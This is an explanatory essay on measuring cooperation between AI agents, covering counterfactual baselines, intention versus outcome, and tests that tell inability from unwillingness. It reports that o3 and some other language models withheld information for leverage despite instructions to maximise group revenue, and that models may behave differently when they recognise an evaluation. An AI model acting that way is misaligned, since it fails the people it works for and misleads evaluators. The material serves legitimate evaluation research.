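A random stand-in cannot show whether an agent helps more than self-interest would require. In *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) propose a measure of cooperation that compares the outcome with the one a self-interested actor would have brought about in similar circumstances, given how the other agents behave and within a chosen horizon of time and space. They argue that earlier formal definitions of cooperation lead to confusion and wrong conclusions. They applied their measure to a varied pool of behaviours in several social dilemmas and predator-prey games, and recommend it to developers who want to know whether a system is cooperative.

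The calculation only requires solving a Markov decision process, a problem in which a single agent chooses actions and the environment responds according to fixed probabilities. If the other agents' policies are fixed, they can count as part of the environment, and the evaluator can search for the policy that earns the most in the open slot. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this approach is correct when the other agents' policies are frozen and fails when they are learning. A fixed policy can still react to other agents, as the copycat's does.

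In the prisoner's dilemma, the most profitable policy against a partner that always cooperates is to defect. An agent that always cooperates instead earns 2/3 less per step, and its partner earns 4/3 more. Against a copycat in a ten-step game, the most profitable policy is to cooperate nine times and defect at the last step, when the copycat can no longer respond. This policy earns 4 in total and leaves the copycat with 2. If the agent cooperates all ten times, both players earn 10/3, so over the whole game the agent earns 2/3 less and the copycat earns 4/3 more.

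With the ten-step horizon, only the last of the ten cooperative moves counts as help worth 4/3. If the evaluator looked only one step ahead, each of the ten would, because the self-interested agent would always defect.

This kind of baseline has some practical limits:

- **Shared rewards.** The policy that earns most for the agent also earns most for its team, so no agent can score above zero. A competent teammate and an ideal one may both get about zero, while a random agent would have shown how much each contributes.
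- **Free help.** When helping costs nothing and brings nothing in return, a self-interested agent has no reason to prefer either choice. The evaluator has to state which one the stand-in makes.
- **Weak searches.** If the focal agent earns more in its own slot than the supposedly self-interested stand-in, the search has missed a more profitable policy.

Whether an agent appears to help or harm others can also depend on the baseline. Suppose a factory could earn 10 by dumping its waste, which would cost the village downstream 6. An agent running the factory installs a filter instead, earning 8 and costing the village 2. The agent harms the village by 2 compared with having no factory, but helps it by 4 compared with a self-interested operator, giving up 2 in earnings to do so.

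Villagers deciding whether to allow the factory need to compare it with having no factory. Economists use a similar comparison in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule for auctions, which charges each participant for what its presence costs the others, and Garrido-Merchán pairs this charge with the counterfactual baselines of reinforcement learning. Comparing the agent with a self-interested operator is better for judging whether it showed restraint. An owner choosing between two operators can compare the factory's earnings under each directly, because the stand-in cancels out.

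### Why the same reward can have different causes

Even a well-chosen baseline does not show why an agent helped or didn't. Suppose an agent needs someone to open a door. One possible helper never receives the request and another reads it but ignores it, so neither affects the agent's reward. A third opens the door to go through it and a fourth opens it to let the agent in, so both have the same positive effect. Reward differences depend only on what agents do in the line-ups that the evaluator runs, so they cannot distinguish agents that behave identically in all of them.

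*Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, reports that people consider both the result and the intention when judging whether someone helped or hindered. Participants watched a red agent try to reach a star in time while a blue agent moved boxes into or out of its way. A computer model estimated blue's effect by removing blue and simulating what red would have done, which is similar to swapping an agent for an absent one. The model estimated blue's intention separately, by inferring which goal would make sense of blue's actions.

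In two of the scenes, participants rated blue about equally likely to have meant to help, but they held blue more responsible for red's success in the scene where red would have failed without help than in the one where red would have succeeded anyway. Across three experiments, a model that combined intention with the counterfactual result best matched participants' judgements of responsibility.

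Inferring intention from a few actions is risky, though. The second experiment included a more sophisticated blue agent that could appear helpful while trying to hinder. Selmonaj and colleagues' Intended Cooperation Values measure an agent's effect on its teammates' certainty, so an agent would get credit for opening a path even if its teammate then goes another way. This separates an attempt from its result, but an agent that opened the path by accident could get the same credit, so the measure doesn't establish intention either.

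To distinguish between explanations, the evaluator has to find situations in which they predict different behaviour.

| Possible explanation | Change to the test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is unable to help | Pay it to help, then separately automate the step it may find difficult | Only automation increases its help |
| The agent is unwilling to help | Pay it to help | It helps more |
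| The agent helps by accident | Use a partner that doesn't need the help | It carries on as before |
| The agent expects something in return | Use a partner that cannot return favours | It stops helping |

These results are only evidence for an explanation. For example, an agent that keeps behaving the same way when nobody needs its help may be acting for its own benefit, or it may not have detected the change.

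### Inability or unwillingness

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried two of these changes on eight language models released in 2025. In each run, ten copies of one model had 20 rounds to complete tasks that required pieces of information held by other agents. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy, so it lost nothing by sharing, but it also earned nothing. All agents were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking, sharing and submitting work promptly.

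The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, the models only had to decide whether to share. When the system answered all the requests, the models had to ask for what they needed and submit their work. In separate runs, the researchers paid senders 10% of a task's value for each piece they shared, or explicitly told the models to ask, share and submit. The table shows the tasks completed as a share of the program's 204, followed by the increase over each model's normal result.

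| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Sharing automated | Increase with payment | Increase with explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 74.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 9.6% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 190.7% | 82.6% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 19.6% | 25.3% |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash had fairly similar normal results, but apparently for opposite reasons. Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily when the system made the requests, but did badly when it had to ask and submit. GPT-5-mini was good at asking and submitting, but its groups did badly when they depended on it to share.

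Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini chose to withhold information. The evidence is strongest for o3, whose groups completed nearly three times as many tasks when they were rewarded for sharing. In addition, 39.3% of o3's recorded private thoughts explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, compared with none for Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers caution that such reasoning may rationalise a choice rather than cause it.

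The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share, rather than unable, is much weaker. In normal runs it answered 94.6% of requests, and its groups completed almost three times as many tasks as when the system made the requests. A model that simply refused to share would not do this. Perhaps o3-mini couldn't cope with so many automatic requests, which would be a kind of inability. Automating the sharing can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the model no longer does the sharing itself. Payment should have overcome unwillingness, but it raised o3-mini's result by only 19.6%.

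GPT-5-mini is in between. It improved with payment, so it was able to share more than it did. But it improved even more with explicit instructions, so it may have misunderstood what the group needed. A payment is also a hint that sharing matters, so an increase after payment does not prove that the agent had been unwilling.

All ten agents changed together in these runs, so the results apply to groups of copies. To study one agent, an evaluator could keep the other nine fixed, send that agent a manageable number of requests, and vary only its payment for answering them.

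### Raising the cost of helping

Making it harder for an agent to help can show how much it will give up to do so. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a game adapted from Melting Pot. A tall agent can pick and eat any fruit, while a short agent can eat only yellow fruit and cannot reach the trees. The tall agent can help by picking yellow fruit and dropping it. A desert placed between the yellow fruit and the red made helping harder, because the tall agent had to walk longer without eating.

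They trained three tall agents to care to different degrees about earning more than the short one. Each agent's reward was its own fruit reward minus

β × max(its recent reward − the short agent's recent reward, 0),

with β set to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. As the desert widened, the agent with the highest β consistently helped more than the middle one, and the agent with the lowest β stopped helping altogether. The test therefore put the three agents in the order that their training would suggest.

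This still doesn't show that the most persistent helper wanted to help. An agent could also reduce its penalty by eating less, so it learned to avoid being ahead, not to avoid leaving its partner hungry. The helper might also have persisted because it is slow to react to any cost. Mao and colleagues therefore require a second test, which checks whether the agent responds normally to rising costs when nobody else is affected. They had not run this test, and they draw no conclusion about the agents' moral motives. They also doubt that the agents would behave differently if the short agent were removed.

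With language models, the change itself may affect the result. The LessWrong post *why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* notes that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and argues that this is especially likely in scenarios far from normal use. An unusual payment or a sudden rise in the cost of helping could reveal that the scenario is a test. The post suggests testing the separate abilities and tendencies behind cooperation instead, because results from a simulated dilemma are a poor guide to other settings unless the evaluator knows what caused them.
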